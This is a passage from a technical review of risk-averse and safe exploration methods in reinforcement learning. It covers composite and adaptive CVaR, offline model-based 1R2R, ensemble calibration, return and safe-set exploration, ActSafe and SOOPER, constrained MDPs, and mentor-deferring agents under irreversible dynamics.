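*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to returns. Its agent trains K networks on different random resamplings of its experience. Each network uses distributional reinforcement learning to predict the whole distribution of the return for every action. To score an action, the agent applies one risk measure to each network's distribution and a second to the K results. This composite risk has the same two layers as Han and colleagues' recursion, but applies them to the return from that point on instead of reapplying them at each step.

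Earlier methods added the two kinds of risk together. Eriksson and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, this is equivalent to replacing the outer risk measure with an average, so the sum gives less weight to epistemic uncertainty. In a numerical test with a mixture of 100 Gaussian distributions, the sum understated the risk, and the composite measure came closer to the CVaR of all the data.

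That ordering does not always hold. In the earlier taxi example with congestion on 20% of days, the CVaR of the whole return at α = 0.5 is 24. The additive method gives 28 and the composite gives 16, so the additive value is closer. By the dual form, the additive value is never below the CVaR of the whole return, because its adversary can change only the probabilities of outcomes within each kind of day. The composite's adversary can also change the probability of each kind of day, so the composite is never above the additive value and is at least as cautious. It can lie on either side of the CVaR of the whole return, and it understates the risk when it lies above.

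Eriksson and colleagues report that, on a simulated highway with ten cars, the composite version had fewer crashes than the additive version and three other algorithms.

### A drone that adjusts its caution in flight

These methods use a fixed α. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, argue that α should change with the situation, just as a good pilot is less careful when cruising in fair weather than when landing in a storm. They tested this on a 27.5-gram drone with four lasers, one in each direction, which cannot detect obstacles between the beams.

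A network learns the quantiles of the return for each possible movement, so the drone can compute the CVaR at any α by averaging the quantiles at levels between 0 and α. The drone can therefore change α in flight without retraining the network. To set α, it measures how far the lower half of the predicted returns spreads below the median. α falls towards 0.1 as this spread grows and rises towards 1 as it shrinks.

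Liu and colleagues trained the drone in simulation and tested it in 100 random layouts for each number of obstacles. These are the results with 12 obstacles:

| Level of caution | Reached the goal | Collided | Average flight time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 |
| Fixed, α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 |
| Fixed, α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 11.8 |

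The remaining flights ran out of time. With α fixed at 0.1, this happened in 24% of flights. With two or six obstacles, the adaptive drone collided slightly more often than the drone with α = 0.1. Its main advantage is speed, with about the same collision rate as the most cautious setting.

The real drone then flew through three 10 × 10 metre areas containing artificial trees, boards and cylinders. Each version made 15 flights. The risk-neutral drone collided in five of them, including all three in the hardest area. The drone with α = 0.1 and the adaptive drone completed every flight, and the adaptive one was about 15% to 20% faster. Such evidence from outside simulation is rare, although a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and a laptop ran the policy. With no collisions in 15 flights, the true collision rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

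The spread that controls α represents aleatoric uncertainty, including the effect of the gaps between the lasers. It does not measure how unfamiliar the surroundings are. Because the update rule adds up the changes in the spread, α depends on how the current spread compares with the spread at the start of the flight. In the flight that Liu and colleagues examined in detail, the drone began at α = 1, when it knew least about the area.

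In a test with a U-shaped obstacle, every version of the drone, including the adaptive one, got stuck in the corner. Liu and colleagues think such shapes were rare in training and propose adding them. Changing α cannot make up for missing experience, because it only changes how the drone weighs the returns it has learned to predict.

### One risk measure for learning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning removes the danger of exploration by learning only from existing records, but this means the agent cannot test its predictions by acting. The main difficulty is distributional shift, where the learned policy leads to situations the data do not cover. A planner searches for the highest predicted return, and some of the highest predictions will be errors in those situations.

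Earlier risk-averse methods used one technique to keep the policy near the data and another to make it avoid bad luck. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use a single risk measure for both. Their algorithm, 1R2R, works as follows:

1. It trains an ensemble of networks on the data. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and the reward.
2. It starts an imagined run from a recorded state, and the current policy chooses an action.
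3. It draws a number of possible next states from the ensemble.
4. It ranks them by estimated value and continues from one of the worst fraction α, chosen at random.
5. After a few such steps, it uses the imagined and recorded data together to improve the policy with a standard algorithm, and starts again.

Where the networks disagree, or where they all predict a lot of noise, the candidates in step 3 differ widely, so the worst of them are very bad. In a one-step example by Rigter and colleagues, a risk-neutral planner chose an action outside the range of the data. With α = 0.1, the planner chose an action within that range, and avoided the action with the highest average outcome there because its outcomes varied too much.

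This is nested CVaR in a single MDP that averages over the posterior. The posterior stays fixed, as in the BR-MDP, but the risk measure here covers chance as well as the model. If both kinds of uncertainty are Gaussian and the value changes linearly with the next state, by K per unit, caution lowers the value by

|K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²) · f(z(α))/α

σ_A is the standard deviation due to chance, and σ_E is the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions. As before, z(α) is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, and f is its density. For α = 0.1, the last factor is about 1.75.

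The formula also shows a weakness of combining the two uncertainties. With K = 1 and no noise, raising σ_E from 0 to 1 adds 1.75 to the penalty. If σ_A is 4, the same increase adds only 0.22. In a noisy environment, moderate disagreement between the networks therefore adds little to the penalty, which does less to keep the policy near the data. A composite risk measure would allow separate adjustments for the two uncertainties, and Rigter and colleagues suggest using one when the estimates of these uncertainties are poorly calibrated.

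1R2R was tested on a currency problem, in which the agent must exchange 100 units at a fluctuating rate before a deadline, and on a simulated HIV treatment with two drugs. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method, and RAMBO is a risk-neutral method that trains against a deliberately pessimistic model.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
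| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with one network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency problem, risk aversion doubled the average over the worst tenth of runs but lowered the overall average by about a fifth. A single network did nearly as well as the ensemble, so most of this gain came from avoiding risk from chance. In the HIV problem, risk aversion improved both measures because it also kept the policy away from situations where the model was wrong. RAMBO achieved almost the same result there without explicitly accounting for risk from chance.

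On a standard set of robot tasks without noise, 1R2R was competitive with the strongest risk-neutral methods. When Rigter and colleagues removed the risk aversion, training became unstable on several datasets. They then added random pushes to two of the robots and measured the average score over the worst 10% of runs. The table averages the scores over four settings for each kind of dataset. CQL is a risk-neutral method that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data.

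| Source of the data | 1R2R | CODAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderately good policy | 31.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Everything recorded while training such a policy | 42.9 | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| A mixture of moderate and expert policies | 36.6 | 36.5 | 58.9 |

On these averages, 1R2R performs best only on the second kind of dataset, although Rigter and colleagues write that it does so on the first two. They acknowledge that it does less well on the mixed data and attribute this to a general weakness of model-based methods. Over all 12 datasets, CQL averages 42.4 and 1R2R 36.9, so CQL, which has no risk measure, gave better protection against bad runs in this test. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and newer offline methods may do better.

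Tuning is a further problem for safety, because Rigter and colleagues chose α and the length of the imagined runs by testing policies in the actual environment. They tuned most of the competing methods in the same way. A hospital that uses offline learning because it cannot experiment on patients could not tune this way. Rigter and colleagues also trained with nested CVaR but measured static CVaR, so the α used in training does not correspond to a particular fraction of bad runs.

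### Confident errors away from the data

All the ensemble methods assume that networks disagree where data are missing, but nothing guarantees this. The networks usually have the same structure and learn from the same or overlapping data, so they may extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. Their disagreement is then small even though data are missing, and the agent gets little warning that the answer may be wrong.

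Lowering α helps little in that case. If all of SENTINEL's networks predict that an unfamiliar manoeuvre is safe, reweighting their predictions cannot make it look dangerous. With K equally weighted networks, lowering the outer α below 1/K has no effect, because at 1/K the agent already uses only the most pessimistic network. 1R2R's Gaussian predictions always include some worse outcomes, but these may be far from the true one.

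Partial errors in the uncertainty estimate also matter. Suppose an ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty at half its true value and there is no noise. Under the 1R2R formula, an agent with α = 0.1 then applies the penalty appropriate for α ≈ 0.45. The designer would believe that the agent guards against the worst tenth of outcomes, but it would be only mildly cautious.

An uncertainty estimate is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 90% of outcomes should fall within the predicted 90% ranges. A designer can check this on data held back from training, but only for the kinds of situation in the data. A partial remedy is to leave a whole category of situations, such as all drives in snow, out of training and then test whether the networks disagree more on that category. The result may still not carry over to hazards that were never recorded.

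Direct evidence on how well networks separate the two uncertainties comes mainly from small problems, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, can serve as a reference. Depeweg and colleagues found that one setting of their approximate training method gave a separation similar to the reference, while two others, including the widely used variational method, did not. In a simple test, the first setting correctly gave high epistemic uncertainty where data were scarce. These networks had only two layers of 20 units.

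*Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) confirms the problem for the same type of network. With a common variational training method, the networks reproduced the training data well but divided the uncertainty inaccurately between its two sources. Different combinations of parameters and random inputs can explain the same data equally well, so a good fit does not show that the division is right. An agent that relies on this division could mistake its own ignorance for randomness in the environment and conclude that there is nothing left to learn.

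Both comparisons concern Bayesian networks with random inputs, so they do not measure the calibration of the ensembles in SENTINEL or 1R2R. The evidence for 1R2R is indirect. Training with a single network instead of an ensemble became unstable on some of the robot datasets, so disagreement between the ensemble's networks must carry some useful information about where the model is unreliable. But a better average score does not show that this disagreement is a dependable warning in the rare situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

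## Safety conditions imposed while the agent learns

A planner that maximises CVaR counts harm as part of the return, so good enough results elsewhere in the tail can outweigh the harm, as in the betting game. The main alternative is to maximise expected reward but forbid exploration that breaks a separate safety condition.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that returns 50 in 90% of runs and 40 in another 9%. In the remaining 1% it falls down a staircase and the return is −100. A slow route always returns 20. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the fast route is (0.09 × 40 + 0.01 × (−100))/0.1 = 26, so the robot takes it and falls in 1% of runs. It prefers the slow route only if α is below 0.07.

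A high CVaR limits the probability of a fall only indirectly. If a fall has a penalty of −100 and no run can return more than 50, a CVaR of at least 20 at α = 0.1 implies that the probability of a fall is at most 2%. With a penalty of −200, the same CVaR would imply at most 1.2%. The limit therefore depends on how the designer scored the fall and the other outcomes. A condition such as "the probability of a fall must not exceed 0.1%" excludes the fast route however high its return.

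Many methods enforce a safety condition only on the final policy. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the term "safe exploration" only for methods in which every policy used during learning is also safe.

### Exploring only where the agent can return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts from how people learn dangerous skills. A novice helicopter pilot stays low enough to land safely by switching off the engine, and a skier avoids a valley that has no lift. Most exploration algorithms take no such precautions because their guarantees assume an ergodic environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, and this assumption fails if the environment contains a trap.

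Their condition concerns a recall at a random time T, for example because fuel is running low. An exploration policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

P( π_r leads from the state at time T back to the home state ) ≥ δ

The probability accounts for both chance and the agent's belief about the transitions. A higher δ makes the agent more cautious. Among the δ-safe policies, the agent chooses the one that maximizes expected reward plus an exploration bonus.

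Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions:

- A list of safe states is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state. If a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing, one crossing satisfies δ = 0.9 but a hundred do not.
- A way back must not merely exist in every possible environment. If the way back is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, an agent that cannot tell them apart may take the wrong one.
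- The average transition probabilities are not enough either. Suppose the only road out of a valley is open with probability 0.5. In the average model, every attempt to leave has an even chance, so the agent is sure to get out eventually. The real road is either open or closed for good, so the probability of return is 0.5.

Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, as a maze. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. In the maze, each variable opens or blocks several passages, and a route home exists in some possible maze only if the puzzle has a solution. (The agent in this maze may also stay at home, which is always safe. Strictly, the proof therefore shows that it is hard to check a given policy, whereas the theorem is about whether any safe policy exists.)

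Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easy to compute. It replaces the belief with the average transition probabilities P̄ and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every step. The penalty comes from the correction

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s, a, s′) − P̄(s, a, s′)) ]

which is zero for known transitions and negative for uncertain ones. They prove that the result is never above the true probability of return. The planner first finds the return policy with the best such bound, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. Both steps are linear programmes.

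The bound can be quite loose. In one example, a move leads to a place from which the way back is open with probability 0.8. In the average model, the agent can keep trying and needs 1.25 attempts on average. Each attempt carries a penalty of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the bound is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6. The agent therefore makes the move only if δ is at most 0.6.

The main test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much Moldovan and Abbeel's rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in the entropy of its belief.

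| Required probability of return | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |

The rover explored more at every safety level than it did unconstrained, because the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A condition based on the average transition probabilities did as badly as no condition, even at a safety level of 0.98. Among the safe rovers, the least cautious learned the most, but Moldovan and Abbeel do not report how often rovers got stuck at each level.

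The required probability also applies to one plan at a time. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so risks can accumulate. If every step carried the full 2% risk that δ = 0.98 allows, the chance of avoiding a trap for 100 steps would be 13%. The condition also ignores harm done along the way, so a helicopter that injures someone and then lands safely at home still satisfies it.

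In the five-step example with a trap, an agent that must be certain it can recover probes first, which lowers its expected return from 37 to 35. An extremely cautious CVaR agent won't even probe, because probing carries a fee. Under the recovery requirement, even an extremely cautious agent can explore as long as a harmless test is available.

### Growing a set of known safe states

A second group of methods starts with a few states that the designer knows to be safe and gradually adds others. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced an algorithm of this kind, SafeMDP, for environments with deterministic transitions. Each state has an unknown safety value, such as the margin before a rover tips over, which must stay above a threshold. A Gaussian process estimates this value for every state, including those that the agent has not visited.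 The basic procedure is:

1. The agent measures the safety value at a state in the safe set and updates the Gaussian process.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound for other states, for example the estimate minus two standard deviations.
3. It adds the states whose lower bound is above the threshold, provided that it can reach them and return through safe states.
4. It goes to a safe state where a measurement would be informative, and repeats the procedure until the set stops growing.

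The method can estimate the safety of unvisited states because it assumes nearby states have similar safety values. Suppose the threshold is 0, and the process has a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of exp(−x²/2ℓ²) between points x metres apart. The rover measures a noise-free value of 2 at its starting point. The lower bound then stays above the threshold for 8.3 metres in every direction if the length scale ℓ is 10 metres, but for only 4.2 metres if ℓ is 5 metres. A designer who overestimates ℓ will let the rover drive over ground about which its measurements provide little information, and a narrow crevasse could lie within the supposedly safe area.

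If the assumptions hold, the agent stays safe with high probability and eventually explores everything it can safely reach. It never finds safe areas that it could reach only by passing through unsafe states, even if the best rewards are there. According to *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), most earlier methods also explored as widely as possible instead of seeking reward, which wastes steps on states irrelevant to the task.

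*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the procedure to random transitions. The agent must have a way to reach each new state and return from it that is safe despite the randomness. In addition to the pessimistic set of states it can already certify as safe, the algorithm also keeps an optimistic set of states that might turn out to be safe.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports a test on a process with three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. With the safety layer, there were no violations in five rounds of exploration, which lasted about 2,000 seconds. Without it, one level briefly fell to 44.8%. The comparison shows that the layer can prevent a violation, though the one in this test was only 0.2 percentage points below the limit.

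### From safe states to safe policies

A table of safe states is impractical for a robot that sees through a camera. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) instead defines a safe set of policies. The agent learns a model of the environment and estimates the model's uncertainty, which gives a range of plausible models. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within a set limit even under the worst plausible model. As the agent collects data, the range shrinks and more policies qualify.

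ActSafe first ignores the reward and runs the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain under its model. It then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. As and colleagues prove that with high probability the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes at least one policy known to be safe at the start, smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise, and uncertainty estimates that contain the true dynamics. They also bound the number of episodes needed to find a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can safely reach, but the bound grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length.

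Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that ActSafe may earn very little reward during its first stage. Their successor to ActSafe, SOOPER, needs a single cautious policy to fall back on, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. In other systems, the fallback could be a human taking over. Before each real action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget.

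Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts a further cost of 3. In familiar surroundings, the allowance for uncertainty might be 1, so the total is 8 and the agent goes ahead. Where the model is less certain, the allowance might be 5, so the total is 12 and the cautious policy takes over.

The agent practises in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering that policy when it can safely earn more. A bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes replaces ActSafe's separate exploration stage.

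SOOPER has the same kind of safety guarantee as ActSafe, and Wendl and colleagues also bound its regret over N episodes by a term of order Γ^3.5 · √N. Here Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment, and it grows with N. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics. The proofs also assume that the cautious policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy from every state, including states the cautious policy would never enter by itself.

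| Test | Safety during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, pendulum and cart-pole | No cost in ten episodes of exploration | Lower than without pessimism |
| ActSafe, navigation by camera | Far fewer violations than the baselines, after a warm-up | Slightly below the best-known baseline, LAMBDA |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | Average cost within the budget throughout | At least as good as every baseline that met the budget |
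| SOOPER, real race car | Average cost within the budget throughout | About twice that of the cautious policy |

The warm-up in ActSafe's camera tests lasted 200,000 steps, during which violations carried no penalty. ActSafe describes guaranteeing safety with an untrained network as impractical and compares the warm-up to practice under supervision. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, but for a real robot these could be the most dangerous steps. The camera tests and SOOPER both measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, so the proofs apply only if that disagreement is well calibrated.

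Wendl and colleagues used SOOPER to train a race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, and repeated the training five times. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch incurred a small cost. In the simulated tasks, they compared the average cost over 128 runs with the budget. "Safe throughout learning" therefore means that the average cost stayed within the budget, though individual runs may have exceeded it. They list limits on the probability of entering particular states and learning without resets between episodes as future work.

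### Limits on average cost

Both systems build on the constrained MDP, which adds a cost function to the ordinary MDP:

maximise E[G(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ d

The agent maximizes its return G(π) while keeping the total cost of a run, C(π), within a budget d. Because cost is separate from reward, the designer does not have to decide how much reward to subtract for a collision. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the agent may enter states that incur a cost only if the budget is above zero.

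With a positive budget, the best policy often chooses at random. Suppose the trap in the five-step example has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05. The agent does best by trying the unknown action in half of all runs and probing first in the other half. Its expected return is 36, and it ends up in the trap in 5% of runs. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example, where an agent must keep its average cost below 0.2 and so moves between three states only part of the time. Moldovan and Abbeel's second step is also a constrained MDP whose solutions choose actions at random. They remove the randomness by picking the safest of the proposed actions, so their rover would always probe.

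A limit on the average cost also permits rare, very large harms. If the limit is 1 per run, it allows both a policy with a cost of 1 in every run and a policy with a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines a CVaR constraint as a limit on the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 0.01, this average is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second, so a limit of 1 excludes only the second.

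In general, an average-cost limit of d allows a disaster of cost K with probability up to d/K, and a CVaR limit of the same size allows it with probability up to αd/K, so neither rules it out. In the example, switching to the CVaR limit reduces the maximum probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Cutting the average-cost limit to 0.01 would achieve the same reduction, but it would also exclude the harmless policy that costs 1 every time.

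*BCPPO* (2026) examined 175 trained policies from several methods and found 18 whose average cost met the budget but whose CVaR exceeded it. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern, so a limit on average cost often controls the tail as well, but a designer cannot rely on it.

CVaR constraints are harder to enforce because, as with CVaR-ML, only the worst fraction of the data provides information about the tail. WCSAC avoids this by assuming that costs follow a Gaussian distribution. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail if the distribution has heavy tails or several peaks. For the policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 once in a thousand runs, the true CVaR at α = 0.001 is 1,000, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of about 107.

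Standard methods for constrained MDPs offer little protection during training. A Lagrangian method maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and raises λ only after the agent has exceeded the cost budget. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which takes small steps and limits how far each new policy can exceed the budget. CPO can still exceed the budget, however, and was among the baselines with more violations than ActSafe.

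### Bayesian versions of the constrained MDP

Bayesian versions put a prior on the transition probabilities and count excess cost as a second kind of regret. The algorithm in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) keeps the expected total violation below a constant no matter how many episodes it runs, while the reward regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Violations must therefore become rare in the long run, but the total can reach that constant in the first few episodes, when a fragile robot is most likely to break. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses posterior sampling for a single long run without episodes, aiming to violate the constraints "as little as possible".

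How an algorithm counts violations also affects what a bound means. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020), which does not use a prior, defines cost regret as the total cost minus the total budget for T steps. It proves that the expected regret grows at most as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the average excess per step shrinks to zero. But steps below the limit can offset steps above it in this sum, so an agent that spends half its time well below the limit and half equally far above it has no cost regret.

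The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes a stricter Bayesian version, which chooses the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable plausible model from among those whose cost is within the budget under the least favourable one. ActSafe's second stage has this form. Optimism about reward encourages the agent to explore but does not weaken the safety condition.

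### Conditions compared with risk-averse objectives

| Approach | What the designer must know | What it guarantees | When the guarantee applies | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return condition | A belief about the transitions | A minimum probability of return under that belief | During learning, for each plan | Small if a harmless test exists, and negative on Mars |
| Safe set of states | Safe starting states and how smooth the safety function is | No unsafe states, with high probability | Throughout learning | Rewards behind unsafe ground are out of reach |
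| ActSafe and SOOPER | A safe policy and a well-calibrated model | Expected cost within the budget, with high probability | In every episode, if the assumptions hold | Lower final reward for ActSafe |
| Standard constrained MDP | A cost function and a budget | Limited average cost, or limited tail cost with CVaR | Usually only for the final policy | Whatever the budget rules out |
| CVaR of the return | A prior, and a reward value for every harm | The best achievable tail average under the prior, if the planner is exact | Over the whole run, including exploration | 24% in car navigation at α = 0.2 |

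A safety condition is suitable for harms that no reward could justify, if the designer can describe them and has a safe place to start. When every option carries some danger, a strict condition may rule out every policy, as it did for the Mars rover, which could not meet a required return probability of 1. CVaR still works in that case, and it needs no safe starting point.

Once a constrained agent has met the safety condition, it has no reason to reduce the danger further, and will take as much risk as the condition allows if that brings more reward. In the trap example, it raises the probability of the trap from 0 to 5% for one extra point of expected return. An agent that maximises CVaR, by contrast, keeps weighing bad outcomes against good ones. A designer can combine the two approaches by having the agent maximise the CVaR of the return under a hard limit on the worst harms, but the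 agent then needs both a safe way to start and a reward scale on which the remaining harms are comparable.

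## Wrong priors, irreversible mistakes and asking for help

The methods in the previous sections all rely on assumptions about the environment, such as a prior, an ensemble of networks or a limit on how quickly safety can change from place to place. If those assumptions are wrong, a cautious agent guards against the wrong outcomes.

In the five-step example, trying the unknown action returns 50 in the good environment and −10 in the bad one, and probing first returns 39 or −1. Suppose the true probability of the bad environment is 0.1, and the agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.11. Its choice depends on the probability it believes:

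| Believed probability of the bad environment | Expected CVaR of trying | Expected CVaR of probing | Choice | True CVaR of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 39 | Try | −4.5 |
| 0.02 | 39.1 | 31.7 | Try | −4.5 |
| 0.05 | 22.7 | 20.8 | Try | −4.5 |
| 0.1 | −4.5 | 2.6 | Probe | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | −10 | −1 | Stay safe | 0 |

With a belief of 0.02, the agent expects to average about 39 over its worst 11% of runs, but the true average is −4.5. Underestimating the probability by a factor of five affects its choice in the same way as multiplying α by five, so it acts like a well-informed agent with α = 0.55. It probes only if its belief is between about 0.06 and 0.107, so overestimating the danger by one percentage point stops it from exploring.

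A lower α can make up for a belief that is too small. With a belief of 0.02, the agent probes if α is between about 0.021 and 0.036. But to choose α in this range, the designer would have to know roughly how wrong the belief is, and could then correct the belief instead.

If the belief is zero, no α helps, because the adversary in the dual form of CVaR can only multiply probabilities. Data cannot raise the belief from zero either, because Bayes' rule also multiplies. If the agent tries the unknown action and loses 10, it has observed something impossible in the only environment it considered. The formula for the posterior then becomes 0/0, so the agent has no belief to plan with.

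### Why an agent that must learn everything ends badly

A designer who distrusts the prior could require the agent to keep exploring until it behaves optimally, whatever its environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if its environment is dangerous enough.

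The possible environments are all those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. They need not be Markov, and the agent never gets a reset. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from its current position. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that in the true environment the agent's value does not approach what it would be if the agent received the maximum possible reward at every future step.

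Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, from some time on, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call its inaccessibility "incapacitation", because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally destroy itself.

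The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to try some course of action, but stops after trying it ten times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the eleventh try, after which every reward is the maximum.
3. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same in both.
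4. In the second environment, it therefore forgoes maximum reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in every environment.

If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε per try, the agent's chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000. A similar theorem holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time, including a version of Thompson sampling.

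The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to agents that are allowed to give up on an action, as a Bayes-optimal agent may. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1/103, and the agent does best never to try it again. The agent may miss a large reward this way, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their theorem.

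### Regret when a mistake is permanent

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no action would help. The regret measure used by Song and colleagues has the same weakness. A stricter definition compares the agent with a good policy that starts from the same initial state and follows its own path, so every step the agent spends in the trap adds to its regret.

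Without outside help, however, no agent can keep this stricter regret low in every environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of the agent's two actions leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and nothing indicates which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, every strategy has an expected regret of (T − 1)/2 over T steps, so the regret per step does not shrink as T grows. Risk aversion does not help, because both actions have the same distribution of returns.

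Unless every mistake is recoverable, the agent needs either enough prior knowledge to avoid the irreversible ones or someone to ask who knows how to avoid them.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, either a human or an existing policy, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. Otherwise it maximises expected return under its belief. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Their proof assumes that the prior includes both the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

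The experiments tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor already knew the most important safety information. The theory does not guarantee safety, because Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

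### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious when it acts by itself as well. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected return in the worst of these models. This return is the policy's pessimistic value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the lowest possible value is 0.
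3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

A higher β, which is unrelated to the β of entropic risk, makes the agent more cautious. In the five-step example with a correct belief, an agent with β = 0.85 ignores the bad environment, because the good one's probability of 0.9 is above β. With β = 0.95 it considers both and stays safe, because that has the best worst case. CVaR changes the weight of the bad environment gradually, whereas under this rule the agent either ignores that environment or plans entirely for the worst case.

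In their main safety theorem, Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the one to cause a given event for the first time. The event must be simple enough for a program within certain limits on time and memory to detect, but the designer doesn't need to define it or even think of it.

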